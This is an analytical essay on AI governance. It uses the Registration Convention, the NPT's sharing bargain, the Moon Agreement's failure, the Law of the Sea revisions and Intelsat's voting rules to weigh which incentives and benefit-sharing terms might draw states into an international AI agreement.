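Launching states that join the Registration Convention must tell the UN, as soon as practicable, the date and place of each launch and the object's basic orbit and general function, among other details. In return, a party that suffers damage from an object it cannot identify may ask the others for help, especially those with tracking equipment.

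That right to help is the only benefit reserved for members. The UN publishes the register, so any government can read it. About 85 percent of all satellites and other spacecraft ever launched are on it, according to UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*. Non-members such as Croatia can also report launches voluntarily, so a state can use the register and contribute to it without ratifying the treaty.

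This probably explains much of the 24-member gap between this convention and the other two, though governments have rarely given their reasons. A state that launches nothing has little to gain by joining, and nobody has much reason to press it to. Once it buys its first satellite, joining would also require it to set up a national register and keep it up to date, and the benefit would still be small. The 13 African states that operate satellites but have not joined the convention are in this position.

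Registration also helps a potential victim less than the word "identification" suggests. The Soviet Union had notified the UN of Cosmos 954 by late November 1977, about two months after launch. But Canada still had to ask Moscow about the satellite's reactor on the day of the crash, and did not get the most useful answers until the end of May 1978.

### The general promise in Article I

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty says that states shall explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries". Brazil and others had the phrase moved into the binding text, but nobody has established that it requires a state to share anything in particular, and a US Senate committee interpreted it as leaving that choice to the United States. In 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted a Benefits Declaration, which encourages cooperation with developing countries but leaves each state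 free to decide every aspect of its participation. The United Nations' *International Space Law Explained* lists the declaration among the legal principles that guide states without binding them.

Under the Liability Convention, Canada could identify who owed it compensation after Cosmos 954, how much to claim and what procedure to use. A country that thinks it has benefited too little from space cannot do any of this under Article I of the Outer Space Treaty. The promise in Article I may have made it easier for governments to vote for the treaty and defend it at home, and it gave developing countries a basis for asking for more. But it was a weak incentive for any state that had to give something up to join.

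### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's exchange

The NPT required a much larger sacrifice than any of the space treaties, so its founding powers had to offer more. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons to other states. Many of those states, including several that American intelligence had judged able to build a bomb within a decade, objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, describes how the two powers began revising the text in the second half of 1967 to promise help with civilian nuclear technology.

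Article IV of the treaty commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear uses. States able to help must also contribute to peaceful uses elsewhere, taking the needs of developing areas into account, as the Arms Control Association's *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* explains. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the treaty's inspections.

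Scholars disagree about whether this was a bargain. Dane Swango argues that the United States did not commit itself to helping the states that gave up nuclear weapons, and that it was willing to share technology with some countries outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was essential to winning over the states that had to give up the weapons, whatever Washington intended.

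Several studies found that countries receiving nuclear assistance were more likely to seek or acquire weapons, since the knowledge needed for a reactor is also useful for a bomb. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. After that test, most major suppliers made assistance conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements. *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons, 2019) uses case studies of governments' decisions to show that these conditions persuaded states to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The findings are compatible, because assistance can spread the means to make weapons while the conditions attached to it can bring states into a treaty that makes a weapons programme harder to start.

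The conditions work only if suppliers apply them together. In 1995 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to sell only to states that put all their nuclear activities under IAEA inspection, but in 2008 they followed the United States in exempting India, which had never joined the NPT (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). Buyers can also turn to a less demanding seller. Gibbons (2021) finds little evidence that Russia and China press their customers to accept the strictest inspections. Egypt got their help with its planned El Dabaa plant while refusing to sign the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

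Stafford and Trager also built a mathematical model of when such an exchange can hold without anyone to enforce it. In the model, a leader and a laggard are racing towards a decisive technology, and the leader offers to share its ordinary discoveries if the laggard stops its own research. When the prize for winning is large, the deal holds only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, the two cooperate when the gap is two steps. At one step the laggard would rather race, and at three or more the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

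Sharing technology can sometimes persuade a laggard to stay out of a race when payments cannot. If the leader only pays, its lead keeps growing until it no longer needs the laggard's restraint and can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. If the leader shares technology, the laggard stays close enough to resume racing, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. The deal can sometimes hold even if one side cannot check what the other is doing. However, sharing works only if any single ordinary discovery is unlikely to produce the decisive technology. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because companies pursue everyday improvements and dangerous abilities largely through the same research.

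### What an AI agreement could offer

The founding powers of an AI agreement could make similar offers, at very different costs to themselves.

| Offer | Cost to the founding powers | Whom it would attract most | Could it spread the hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Embarrassment, and clues to what their models can do | States that run foreign models and have few experts | Slightly, if a warning reveals a weakness before anyone fixes it |
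| Compensation for cross-border harm | Possibly very large bills | States exposed to AI accidents but with no developers of their own | No |
| Shared safety testing | Staff time and some commercial secrecy | States with regulators or testing institutes | Yes, if a test shows how to draw out a dangerous ability |
| Use of models over the internet | Computing capacity, and control over who gets it | States that want AI services but don't need to build the models | Somewhat, through misuse, but the provider can cut off a user |
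| Advanced chips, or copies of the models themselves | Part of their technical lead | States that want their own AI industry | Yes, and the founders cannot easily take them back |

If the founding powers publish every incident warning, states can benefit without joining, as they can with the UN register. If they warn only members, a dangerous model could spread through a non-member's data centres and harm everyone. It would be better to make the basic alert public and reserve practical help for members. Following the Rescue Agreement's rule on hazardous debris, a member that found a runaway system on its territory could call on the developer's government to help shut it down, under the member's own direction.

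That help would have to include answers to the affected member's questions. After Cosmos 954 came down in Canada, the Soviet Union offered to send specialists, but Canadian officials said they urgently needed a full reply to their questions. An AI agreement should therefore set a deadline, in hours or days, for telling an affected member what the system can do and how to stop it.

**Compensation** would be worth most to countries with no AI companies. It is the only one of the five offers that shares no technology, information or access. It would also be the hardest to write. The Cosmos 954 satellite had one owner, and its fragments could be traced. An AI model might be trained in one country, modified in a second and used by criminals in a third, and might then cause damage in fifty others. Washington and Beijing would probably reject a no-fault rule covering all of that.

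The founding powers could accept narrower liability, covering only accidents in which a developer loses control of its own system. The state where the developer trained the system would pay, up to a fixed limit, and could recover the money from the company. The Cosmos settlement suggests also listing the costs that victims can recover, including investigation and clean-up, and making awards binding on both sides. The founding powers would be taking a bigger risk than in 1971, because a single AI failure could cause losses in many countries at once.

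The IAEA already helps countries that are new to nuclear energy to prevent accidents and theft, which also protects their neighbours. International help with AI safety testing could work in much the same way. In 2024 ten countries and the European Union belonged to an international network of government AI safety institutes (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). A government without such an institute would gain more from training and staff than from test results it couldn't interpret.

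Some tests are dangerous to share because of what they contain. For example, a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may include the questions a weapon maker would ask. The founding powers could share general methods and results with every member and keep those questions within a small group, but the other members would then have to take some conclusions on trust.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement proposal, described earlier, makes advanced chips the main incentive for joining. States could import them only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Belfield points out that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. That should make it easier for chip suppliers to hold to common conditions than it has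 been for nuclear suppliers.

If American and Chinese chipmakers came to compete for the same customers, a government could do as Egypt did and buy from whichever side set fewer conditions. It would therefore be valuable for the United States and China to agree on common export conditions, even if they agreed on little else.

Chips are also harder to supply safely than reactors. Nuclear suppliers can sell a reactor while restricting enrichment and reprocessing, the processes that yield material for bombs. The same chips can run AI models or train them, so the conditions of a chip sale would have to cover how buyers used the chips for years afterward.

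Letting other countries use models over the internet avoids most of this, because the provider keeps the model and can watch for misuse. But the provider can also withdraw access, which makes the offer less dependable for the recipient. Stafford and Trager mention such access as an alternative to sharing the knowledge behind a technology, and it has the same weakness as paying a laggard to stay out. A country that gave up its own programme in exchange for access could fall so far behind that the provider no longer had any reason to keep providing it. To make the promise credible, the founding powers could commit to long contracts, require at least two suppliers, and have an independent body decide whether a member had broken the rules before anyone cut off its access.

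Most countries would not need much persuading. A limit on training would hardly restrict them now, so warnings, help with testing and compensation might be enough to bring them in. The few states that could plausibly build their own frontier models would be giving up that option, and warnings and compensation would not make up for it. The founding powers would have to offer them dependable access to models or chips, or accept that some would stay out.

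## Sharing future gains: how the Moon Agreement failed

The founding powers of an AI agreement could share warnings, testing methods or chips from the first day, because they already have them. Promising a share of future profits is harder. Negotiators tried to do that in only one of the five space treaties, the Moon Agreement, for the Moon's minerals. It is also the only one of the five that no launching state has joined.

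### A draft to fill the committee's time

Argentina, Poland and France raised the subject of a Moon treaty in COPUOS in 1969. In July 1970 the Argentine delegate, Aldo Armando Cocca, proposed a short agreement covering only the Moon's natural resources, which he called the common heritage of mankind. COPUOS did not act on his text, but Buono (2024), in *Governing the Moon*, regards him as the treaty's most important author. In June 1971 the Soviet Union sent the UN a complete draft treaty, with a letter from Gromyko urging states to use the Moon "for the benefit of all mankind", as The Press' *Lunar pact sought* (1971) reported.

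The Soviet draft had little to do with Cocca's idea. A Soviet delegate later said its "basic purpose" was to keep rules on exploiting the Moon's resources out of the treaty, according to testimony in *The Moon Treaty* (1980), the record of hearings by the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

American officials did not take the draft very seriously. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Visit to Mr. Herb Reis, U.N. Delegation* (1971) records a conversation on 16 August between two officers of the spy-satellite agency and Herbert Reis, a lawyer at the US mission to the UN. By the officers' account, the draft almost exactly duplicated the Outer Space Treaty, apart from a provision on sharing Moon rocks with scientists, and the mission suspected that Moscow had proposed it to keep COPUOS occupied. A busy committee suited the agency, because COPUOS was about to finish the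 Liability Convention and would then have "surplus energy" for awkward questions, such as where space legally begins and what satellites may observe from orbit.

A second memorandum, dated 1 September and written after a US–Soviet meeting on the committee's priorities, described the treaty as having been proposed "largely as a time consumer" and recorded that the United States would support it. Stefan-Michael Wedenig and Jack Wright Nelson, who quote the memorandum in McGill University's *The Moon Agreement*, suspect the two powers of negotiating in bad faith. That may be fair for 1971, but the memoranda mostly record what American officials assumed about Soviet motives, and by spring 1972 the United States wanted something from the talks.

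Some governments thought the Outer Space Treaty's ban on territorial claims also ruled out mining. Roberts Owen, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate hearings that the United States saw the Soviet draft as a chance to make clear that mining was legal. In April 1972 the American delegation proposed calling the natural resources of the Moon and other celestial bodies "the common heritage of all mankind". Reis explained the policy to the Legal Subcommittee less than nine months after his talk with the spy agency. *Common Heritage of Mankind* (Lu 2010) reprints his statement, which paired the principle with the need to encourage investment. President Nixon had proposed the same principle for the deep seabed in 1970. American lawyers believed that the phrase created no substantive rules.

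A joint paper from Egypt and India, submitted three days before the American one, would have made the benefits of the Moon's resources available to all peoples and required states to consider the needs of developing countries when distributing them. *Celestial Aspirations, Terrestrial Realities* (Kroiß, 2026) places this demand within the 1970s campaign for a New International Economic Order, in which former colonies sought fairer terms of trade and more control over resources.

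The Soviet Union resisted the phrase "common heritage of mankind" for seven years. Its delegates argued that heritage implied inheritance and therefore property, which nobody could have on the Moon. They also argued that international law recognised states rather than "mankind". The Space Studies Institute counts almost thirty drafts on resources alone between 1972 and April 1978. Austria submitted a compromise text in 1978, and the Soviet Union accepted it a year later, after the other delegations agreed to define common heritage only by the agreement's own provisions. COPUOS approved the treaty by consensus in July 1979, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote in December.

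The Moon Agreement therefore began much as the Outer Space Treaty had. A superpower submitted a full draft to the same committee under the same consensus rule, so the lack of such a draft cannot explain why the agreement failed.

### What Article 11 requires

Most of the argument concerns a single article. In the UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979), "the Moon" also covers every other body in the solar system except the Earth, so Article 11 applies to asteroids too. Its main provisions are:

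- The Moon and its natural resources are the common heritage of mankind, an idea that "finds its expression" in the agreement itself (paragraph 1).
- No state, company or person can own the Moon's surface, what lies beneath it, or natural resources "in place" (paragraph 3).
- The parties "undertake to establish an international regime" to govern the exploitation of these resources when it is "about to become feasible" (paragraph 5).
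- The regime's main purposes include orderly and safe development, rational management, wider opportunities to use the resources, and "an equitable sharing by all States Parties" in the benefits. The sharing must give special consideration to the needs of developing countries and to the efforts of countries that helped to explore the Moon (paragraph 7).
- Anything that parties do with the resources must be compatible with these purposes (paragraph 8).

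*The Appropriateness of the Moon Agreement for Lunar Exploration and Use* (Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland, 2010) stresses that "equitable" does not mean "equal", since the treaty's article protects both countries that invest and poor countries. But the article does not specify how much weight each group gets. If a state paid to mine a billion dollars' worth of platinum from an asteroid, a regime that let it keep 90 percent and one that let it keep 10 percent could both count as equitable.

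Owen told the senators that the legal duty was small. Miners could own what they extracted, because the ban on ownership covered only resources still in place. The United States had said repeatedly, without being contradicted, that mining need not wait for the regime. Parties would eventually have to negotiate the regime in good faith, but any state that disliked the result could decline it and carry on. Owen expected the negotiating conference to be 15 to 30 years away, and he acknowledged that nobody had decided how voting there would work.

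### The campaign in the United States

The treaty's most determined opponent was the L5 Society, a group of about 4,000 enthusiasts for space settlement. It took its name from a point on the Moon's orbit where a spacecraft could stay put. Its lawyer, Leigh Ratiner, warned a congressional subcommittee against the treaty three months before the General Assembly adopted it (Ratiner 1979, *Moon Treaty Attacked in Testimony to House*). Ratiner had helped to negotiate for the United States at the UN conference on the law of the sea, where governments had been working for years on rules for mining the deep seabed, which they had also called the common heritage of mankind.

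Ratiner did not dispute that the Moon Agreement left the meaning of "common heritage" open. He argued that this would not matter, because most governments already understood the phrase as common property and would bring that understanding to the conference. He expected them to create an authority that gave the United States one vote and could refuse permission to mine, take a share of the profits and force companies to sell their technology. He told the Senate that four of the UN's five official languages rendered "heritage" as "property". This was an overstatement, since the French *patrimoine* and the Spanish *patrimonio* can mean heritage as well as assets.

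The treaty's wording gave Ratiner better evidence than its translation did. Lu quotes the General Assembly's 1970 declaration on the seabed, which called for "orderly and safe development", "rational management", expanding opportunities, and an equitable sharing of benefits, with particular consideration for developing countries. The Moon Agreement lists the same purposes in the same order, adding only that the sharing should also consider the efforts of countries that had helped explore the Moon. Owen was right that the Moon regime did not legally have to resemble the seabed regime, but Ratiner's prediction was reasonable because negotiators had copied the Moon regime's aims from the seabed declaration.

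Owen's department also asked large aerospace and mining companies and their trade associations for their views. About half of those that replied thought the treaty would discourage private mining, and the other half could accept it if the United States attached its own interpretation when ratifying. Companies had reason to worry even without a legal ban, because few would spend 15 years developing mining equipment when a future conference might set the terms for mining.

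Senators Frank Church and Jacob Javits, the two ranking members of the Foreign Relations Committee, asked the State Department to reconsider the treaty, and aerospace companies advertised against it, according to Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm*. *Moon Treaty Update* (Henson, 1980) reported that no member of Congress had publicly expressed support for the treaty. Henson was writing for the L5 Society's own newsletter, but the treaty's natural defenders also showed little enthusiasm. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, described his attitude to it as "massive indifference", according to L5 News' *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980).

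President Carter ordered several agencies to review the treaty, but they never reported. Under Ronald Reagan, officials called it a "dead issue", according to L5 News' *UN Moon Treaty Falling to US Opposition Groups* (1982). No president has signed the treaty, and in April 2020 Donald Trump issued an executive order that expressly rejected it.

At the hearings, Ratiner had proposed that the United States ask COPUOS to negotiate a protocol defining common heritage, so that the Senate could judge the treaty and the protocol together. Asked whether other governments would accept a definition that suited Washington, he said they probably would not. Senator Adlai Stevenson suggested that the governments had left the phrase undefined because they could not agree on a definition. Ratiner disagreed, but Stevenson's explanation fits the seven years of drafting better. The negotiators got their text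 through a consensus committee by leaving the phrase vague, which then made the treaty hard to defend in Washington.

The Soviet Union never signed either, even though it had written the first full draft and obtained the wording it wanted on common heritage. Most likely this was because it had long disliked the idea. Once the Americans had lost interest, signing would also have meant binding itself without the United States. The agreement entered into force in July 1984 with the Philippines, Uruguay, Chile, the Netherlands and Austria as its first parties, none of which could reach the Moon.

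### Four explanations

Domestic opposition explains much of why the United States stayed out of the Moon Agreement. But senators had distrusted the Outer Space Treaty too, and they approved it without dissent after an administration that wanted it answered their objections. In 1980 no agency was willing to fight for the Moon Agreement, which is probably why the L5 Society, with 4,000 members, could help stop it. The Soviet Union also stayed out, though it had no L5 Society or independent Senate.

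The American refusal probably did influence other countries. Ratiner predicted that Japan and Western Europe, except France, would wait to see what the United States did, and Henson reported that Venezuela would not sign unless the United States signed first. Venezuela eventually joined in 2016, when it was almost certainly no longer waiting for the United States.

Jakhu and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, that states ratify treaties when they need them and for decades nobody was active on the Moon. No spacecraft made a soft landing there between 1976 and 2013. Canada gave the UN a similar reason in 1998. But if states joined only the treaties they needed, most would have stayed out of the Rescue Agreement, which dozens joined when only two countries had sent a person into space.

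Lunar activity has also resumed, but the states responsible for it still have not joined the agreement. China has landed several spacecraft since 2013. India signed in 1982 and landed near the Moon's south pole in 2023, but has not ratified. Listner's *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia's withdrawal from the Moon Agreement* reproduces the UN's list of parties, which shows that nine states, half of all that have ever joined, did so between 2001 and 2018; none of the nine is a launching state.

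One of the nine, Saudi Arabia, joined in 2012 and later left. In July 2022 it signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles led by the United States that permits mining. On 5 January 2023 it notified the UN of its withdrawal from the Moon Agreement, which took effect a year later. Wedenig and Nelson note that no state had previously withdrawn from any of the five space treaties. Saudi Arabia gave no reason. Listner thinks it wanted to license space mining under its own law, as its rival the United Arab Emirates already could, and did not want to be left behind, which is a plausible guess. The Accords did not oblige Saudi Arabia to leave. Australia and Mexico have signed them and remain in the Moon Agreement, and Australia told COPUOS that it considers the two compatible.

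This record suggests that few states joined while there was little lunar activity because the treaty offered most of them nothing they could use. When lunar activity resumed, joining seems to have become less attractive to states with a real prospect of mining.

The founding powers may have lost control of the text, but the evidence for this is weak. COPUOS had grown to 47 members by the time it approved the Moon Agreement, and most of the newcomers were developing countries. The Heritage Foundation's *How the U.N. Is Off Course in Outer Space*, a conservative critique, treats the agreement as a product of their economic programme. But the American delegation had formally proposed common heritage, and because COPUOS worked by consensus, it could have blocked any clause. A legal commentary, *Agreement governing the activities of states on the Moon*, cites the UN's role as depositary, in place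 of the superpowers, as a sign of weakening superpower control. But the Registration Convention also made the UN Secretary-General its depositary, and it spread widely.

By joining the Moon Agreement, the powers would have given up control over what happened after it was signed. Under Article I of the Outer Space Treaty, each state decides for itself how its space activities will benefit others. Under Article 11 of the Moon Agreement, a conference of all the parties would write the rules for sharing, and the few states able to mine would be a small minority. They could refuse the result, as Owen said, but only by leaving a process they had promised to take part in.

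The resource clause is therefore the best explanation for the agreement's failure, provided that it includes this loss of future control. *The Moon Agreement Forty Years Later* (Mayer 2022) describes negotiations that centred on the use of resources and on whether to cover other celestial bodies, while governments agreed on the substance of most other provisions.

Some of those provisions would be useful now. Article 15 opens all stations on the Moon to other parties, without the condition of reciprocity that worried American negotiators in 1966. Article 7 requires parties to protect the lunar environment, a rule Japan sought without success in 1966. Neither rule binds any state that has landed on the Moon, because of the quarrel over Article 11.

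### The Law of the Sea Convention

The phrase "common heritage of mankind" is not enough on its own to make a treaty fail. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, applies the phrase to the deep seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. By 2016, 168 parties had joined the convention, according to Zecevic (2017), in *Governing the Global Commons*.

The original seabed rules were much more specific than Article 11. According to Lu, a mining company would have had to apply to an International Seabed Authority, which could limit production to protect mines on land. The company would have had to identify two sites, one for itself and one for the Authority, which could mine through its own company, the Enterprise. The Authority could also have compelled the sale of technology not available on the open market, and would have taxed the miner and distributed the proceeds. Ratiner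 had feared very similar rules for the Moon.

Industrialised countries refused to join on these terms. The convention needed sixty ratifications to enter into force and did not receive the sixtieth until November 1993. Almost all of them came from developing countries, so the Authority would have begun work with almost no members able to mine or to fund it.

In July 1994, after talks among governments on both sides, the UN adopted an agreement that changed the seabed rules. According to Jakhu and colleagues, it ended compulsory technology transfer, reduced other obligations for industrialised states, and dropped the insistence on a majority for developing countries in the Authority's council. It also reserved a council seat for the world's largest economy, which meant the United States. The text kept the principle of common heritage. Germany, France, Japan, China, Russia and Britain all joined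 between 1994 and 1997.

The United States did not ratify the revised convention. President Clinton sent it to the Senate in October 1994, and the Foreign Relations Committee has approved it twice, but the full Senate has never voted on it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for deep-sea mining under American law instead of the International Seabed Authority's rules. The revision removed an obstacle for most industrialised countries but could not overcome opposition in Washington, where just over a third of the Senate can block a treaty.

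The comparison with the Moon is hard to interpret because the convention also gives coastal states economic rights up to 200 nautical miles from shore and protects navigation. Any state with a coast or a merchant fleet could use these benefits at once, and sixty states ratified the convention before anyone changed the seabed rules. Zecevic tested two theories of international relations on the two treaties and found that they explained the difference in membership equally well, which is unsurprising with only two cases. The comparison still shows that the phrase alone does not keep states out, and that the rules attached to it make a large difference.

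| Text | What it promises | Who settles the terms | Did the states expected to pay join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, Article I (1967) | Space activities that benefit all countries | Each state, for itself | Yes |
| Moon Agreement, Article 11 (1979) | Equitable sharing of mining benefits | A later conference of all parties | No |
| Law of the Sea Convention, 1982 version | Shared revenue, an international mining company, transfer of technology | The text, and an Authority that industrialised states expected to be outvoted in | Almost none |
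| Law of the Sea Convention, as changed in 1994 | Shared revenue on easier terms | The text, and an Authority in which they have more say | Most, but not the United States |

States that expected to pay stayed out when the price was high or when others would set it later. They joined when the promise cost nothing or when they could see and influence the cost. The evidence for the last row is weaker than it looks, because nobody was mining the deep seabed commercially in the 1990s, so the industrialised states were agreeing to payments they might never have to make.

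Governments also had a reason to repair the seabed rules, since they wanted the rest of the convention. The Moon Agreement came up for possible revision that same year, 1994, because Article 18 put the question on the General Assembly's agenda ten years after the agreement entered into force. ESA's *Moon Agreement* lists the resolution that dealt with the question, but the text did not change. Only nine states were parties by then, and the powers that had not joined wanted nothing else in the treaty badly enough to bargain over Article 11.

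### Sharing the gains of advanced AI

The best-known proposal of this kind for AI is the windfall clause, which researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2020. AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous compared with the world economy. The reasoning is that a company gives up little by promising away a fortune it doesn't expect to make. The same reasoning should have helped the Moon Agreement, since the mining conference was decades away and the United States would have given up nothing by signing in 1980, but people who thought the eventual loss might be unlimited did not see it as small.

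OpenAI has already tried a version of this promise. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and assigned anything beyond that to its non-profit parent. In October 2025, when very large returns had become easier to imagine, it replaced the cap with ordinary shares, of which the non-profit received about a quarter. Governments would find a treaty harder to change than OpenAI found its own promise, but they could leave it, as Saudi Arabia left the Moon Agreement.

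The likely winners are less certain in AI than they were on the Moon, which favours a deal. In 1979 everyone knew which countries might mine the Moon and which could only hope for a share. Today neither the United States nor China can be sure of leading in AI ten years from now, so each might value a sharing clause as insurance against falling behind. This gives them a reason to make promises to each other, but much less reason to make any to countries with no chance of leading.

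Negotiators could promise a share now, leave the question out, or set a date to revisit it. If they promise a share, the history of space treaties suggests using a formula rather than a principle, because each government can then calculate the most it would owe. Suppose the frontier developers of all parties owed 10 percent of any combined yearly profits above 1 percent of world output. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the threshold would be $1.2 trillion. The last column also caps payments at 0.1 percent of world output.

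| Combined yearly profit | Profit above the threshold | Payment at 10 percent | Payment with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | None | None | None |
| $2 trillion | $0.8 trillion | $80 billion | $80 billion |
| $5 trillion | $3.8 trillion | $380 billion | $120 billion |

The $80 billion would be about two-fifths of what rich countries spent on foreign aid in 2024, or $20 a year for each of the four billion people in the poorer half of the world. It would matter a great deal as a fund for health or electricity, but very little if it were divided into cash payments to individuals.

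The ceiling makes the clause easier to sign but much less fair. If profits reached $5 trillion, the kind of situation the clause exists for, the ceiling would cut the payment by more than two-thirds. The Moon Agreement suggests that a founding power would insist on a ceiling anyway, and a poor country would do better with $120 billion from states that had joined than with a larger sum that states outside the agreement wouldn't have to pay. A clause based on profits would also miss gains that companies reinvested, moved to low-tax countries or passed on to customers through lower prices. Negotiators might need to use revenue instead, though that would penalise companies with high sales and low profits.

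Leaving out the sharing of gains would be quickest, and it is right for an agreement to report incidents and share tests, because members give up nothing that they would need a share of profits to make up for. A general sentence about AI benefiting all countries, modelled on Article I of the Outer Space Treaty, would do no harm, but it should avoid the words "common heritage", which are now associated with forty years of argument about the seabed.

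Silence on sharing gains would be much harder to justify in a treaty that limited training. States outside the founding group would give up the chance to build frontier models while American and Chinese companies kept earning money from the ones they already had, so those states would ask for a share before signing. The problem is smaller for a chips agreement, because its members would receive hardware and could earn their own profits with it.

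A review date would let negotiators finish the safety rules without settling how to share future gains. Article 18 of the Moon Agreement is a poor model because it set the first review ten years after entry into force and made no provision for a review that achieved nothing. Its other trigger, exploitation being "about to become feasible", would be useless for AI, which is already profitable. A measurable trigger would work better, such as the first year in which combined profits passed half of the threshold, with a conference within a year.

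Delay would still favour the states that held the profits. To prevent that, the treaty could include a modest default formula that applied if the conference failed, so those states would have to negotiate to get different terms. But their lawyers would treat the default as the real promise and bargain over it from the start.

For a treaty limiting training, the most practical combination is probably a capped formula in a separate protocol, with a review date for the cap. Governments could then join the limits without first agreeing on the money. Combining the two in one treaty could give states more reason to fix a bad formula. States wanted the rest of the Law of the Sea Convention enough to repair its seabed rules, but that took twelve years. With a separate protocol, other states would need some protection, because the founding powers might collect everyone's signatures on the limits and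 then neglect the protocol. The founders could sign both on the same day, and other states could make their acceptance of the limits conditional on the protocol's entry into force.

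## Starting with one bloc and opening to the rest

The United States and the Soviet Union both sat on the committee that wrote the five space treaties, but an AI agreement might have to begin without one of the two main rivals, as the Secure Chips Agreement would. The most successful example of this in space law and diplomacy is Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States founded it in 1964 with a group of allied and neutral countries, and the Soviet Union responded in 1971 with Intersputnik. At the start of 2025, UNOOSA counted 149 parties to the agreement behind Intelsat's successor and 26 to Intersputnik's, with Russia a party to both.

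### What Intelsat gave its members

In the early 1960s a telephone call between continents went by radio or through one of a few undersea cables. American engineers had a clear lead in communications satellites, and in 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to build a global system. But a satellite link needs a ground station at each end, so Comsat could not carry international calls unless other governments agreed to build stations and let their telephone companies connect.

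The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reprints the founding text, whose preamble cites UN Resolution 1721 (1961) for the principle that satellite communication should be available to all nations without discrimination. The same resolution later supplied parts of the Outer Space Treaty. Governments signed one agreement, and then either they or their telephone companies signed a second, commercial one. Each member paid a fixed percentage of the cost, initially estimated at $200 million, and owned the same percentage of the satellites.

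Intelsat members got telephone and television links, a say in running the system and a return on their investment. They could also hope for manufacturing work, because Intelsat was supposed to spread contracts among members roughly in proportion to their shares when bids were about equal in quality, price and delivery time. British and American engineers ran seminars to teach other countries how to build and operate ground stations. A poor country could buy a tiny share and still make the same calls as a rich one, and non-members could buy capacity too.

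Eleven states were full members at the start, according to Via Satellite's *SSPI Timeline* (2010): the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, West Germany, Spain, Austria, Norway, Switzerland and the Vatican. By 1973 there were about eighty members. Most of the newcomers were developing countries that had no part in the original agreement, and they joined because they could use the service immediately.

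### How the United States held control, and how it let go

Members voted in proportion to their shares. Based on the shares listed in 1964, Comsat had 61 percent of the votes, the West European members had 30.5 percent, and Australia, Canada and Japan together had 8.5 percent. Comsat could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. It also managed the satellites.

For fourteen kinds of decision, including the choice of satellite, the main budgets and the price of using the system, the agreement required Comsat to have the support of partners with at least 12.5 votes in addition to its own. That was about a third of the votes it did not hold. The extra requirement fell to 8.5 votes if the members had not agreed on the satellites for the global system within sixty days. The lower figure also applied to overdue budgets, contracts and launches for the system's early stages.

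| Members in favour | Votes | Passes at first (73.5 needed) | Passes after sixty days (69.5 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comsat alone | 61 | No | No |
| Everyone except Comsat | 39 | No | No |
| Comsat, Australia, Canada and Japan | 69.5 | No | Yes |
| Comsat, Britain and France | 75.5 | Yes | Yes |

The lower threshold equals the combined share of Australia, Canada and Japan, which is probably not a coincidence. A united Western Europe could delay the choice of satellite for two months but not prevent it.

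The agreement also protected Comsat against newcomers. Existing shares shrank to make room for each new member, but countries not on the original list could never hold more than 17 percent in total, so Comsat's share could not fall below 50.6 percent.

Other governments put up with this partly because the founders had called the arrangements interim. Their agreement required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, followed by a conference, and promised every party a chance to influence general policy under the new arrangements. The conference opened in 1969 and took more than two years. The permanent agreement opened for signature on 20 August 1971, exactly seven years after the first one (Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty series, 1972).

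Under the new rules, a member's share depended on how much it used the satellites, and no member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes on the board. A major decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four board members, or the support of all but three board members, however many votes they held. With 40 percent, the United States could still block most proposals it disliked, but it could no longer block one that nearly all the other board members supported. Governments also gained an assembly in which each had one vote, though it dealt mainly with general policy. Comsat stopped managing the satellites in 1979, by which time its share had fallen to about a quarter.

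Washington gave up its majority because it needed other countries in the network. Every new ground station made the network more valuable to American callers, and European governments were starting to plan satellites of their own. Washington also gave up fairly little, since American companies still built most of the satellites and NASA launched them.

NASA's launch monopoly caused more trouble than the voting rules. The United States used it to protect Intelsat, agreeing to launch Symphonie, a French and West German communications satellite, only if its owners did not use it to compete commercially with Intelsat. That condition was one of the reasons America's European allies paid for their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979 and soon took customers from NASA.

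### Why the Soviet Union stayed out until 1991

Any member of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the body that coordinates radio frequencies, could join Intelsat. The Soviet Union was a member, so the text of the agreement did not exclude it. But few of the world's international calls passed through Moscow, so votes based on traffic would have given the Soviet Union less influence than several medium-sized American allies.

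The Soviet Union and seven of its allies presented a plan for a rival to Intelsat at the UN in 1968. Nine states signed the Intersputnik agreement in Moscow in November 1971, and each had one vote, although the Soviet Union supplied the satellites. Intersputnik attracted few members despite a voting rule that sounded much fairer than Intelsat's, because its service covered less of the world and reached fewer of the places people wanted to call.

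The government in Beijing did not hold China's seat at the ITU until 1972, so a clause that looked open to everyone left out the most populous country in the world.

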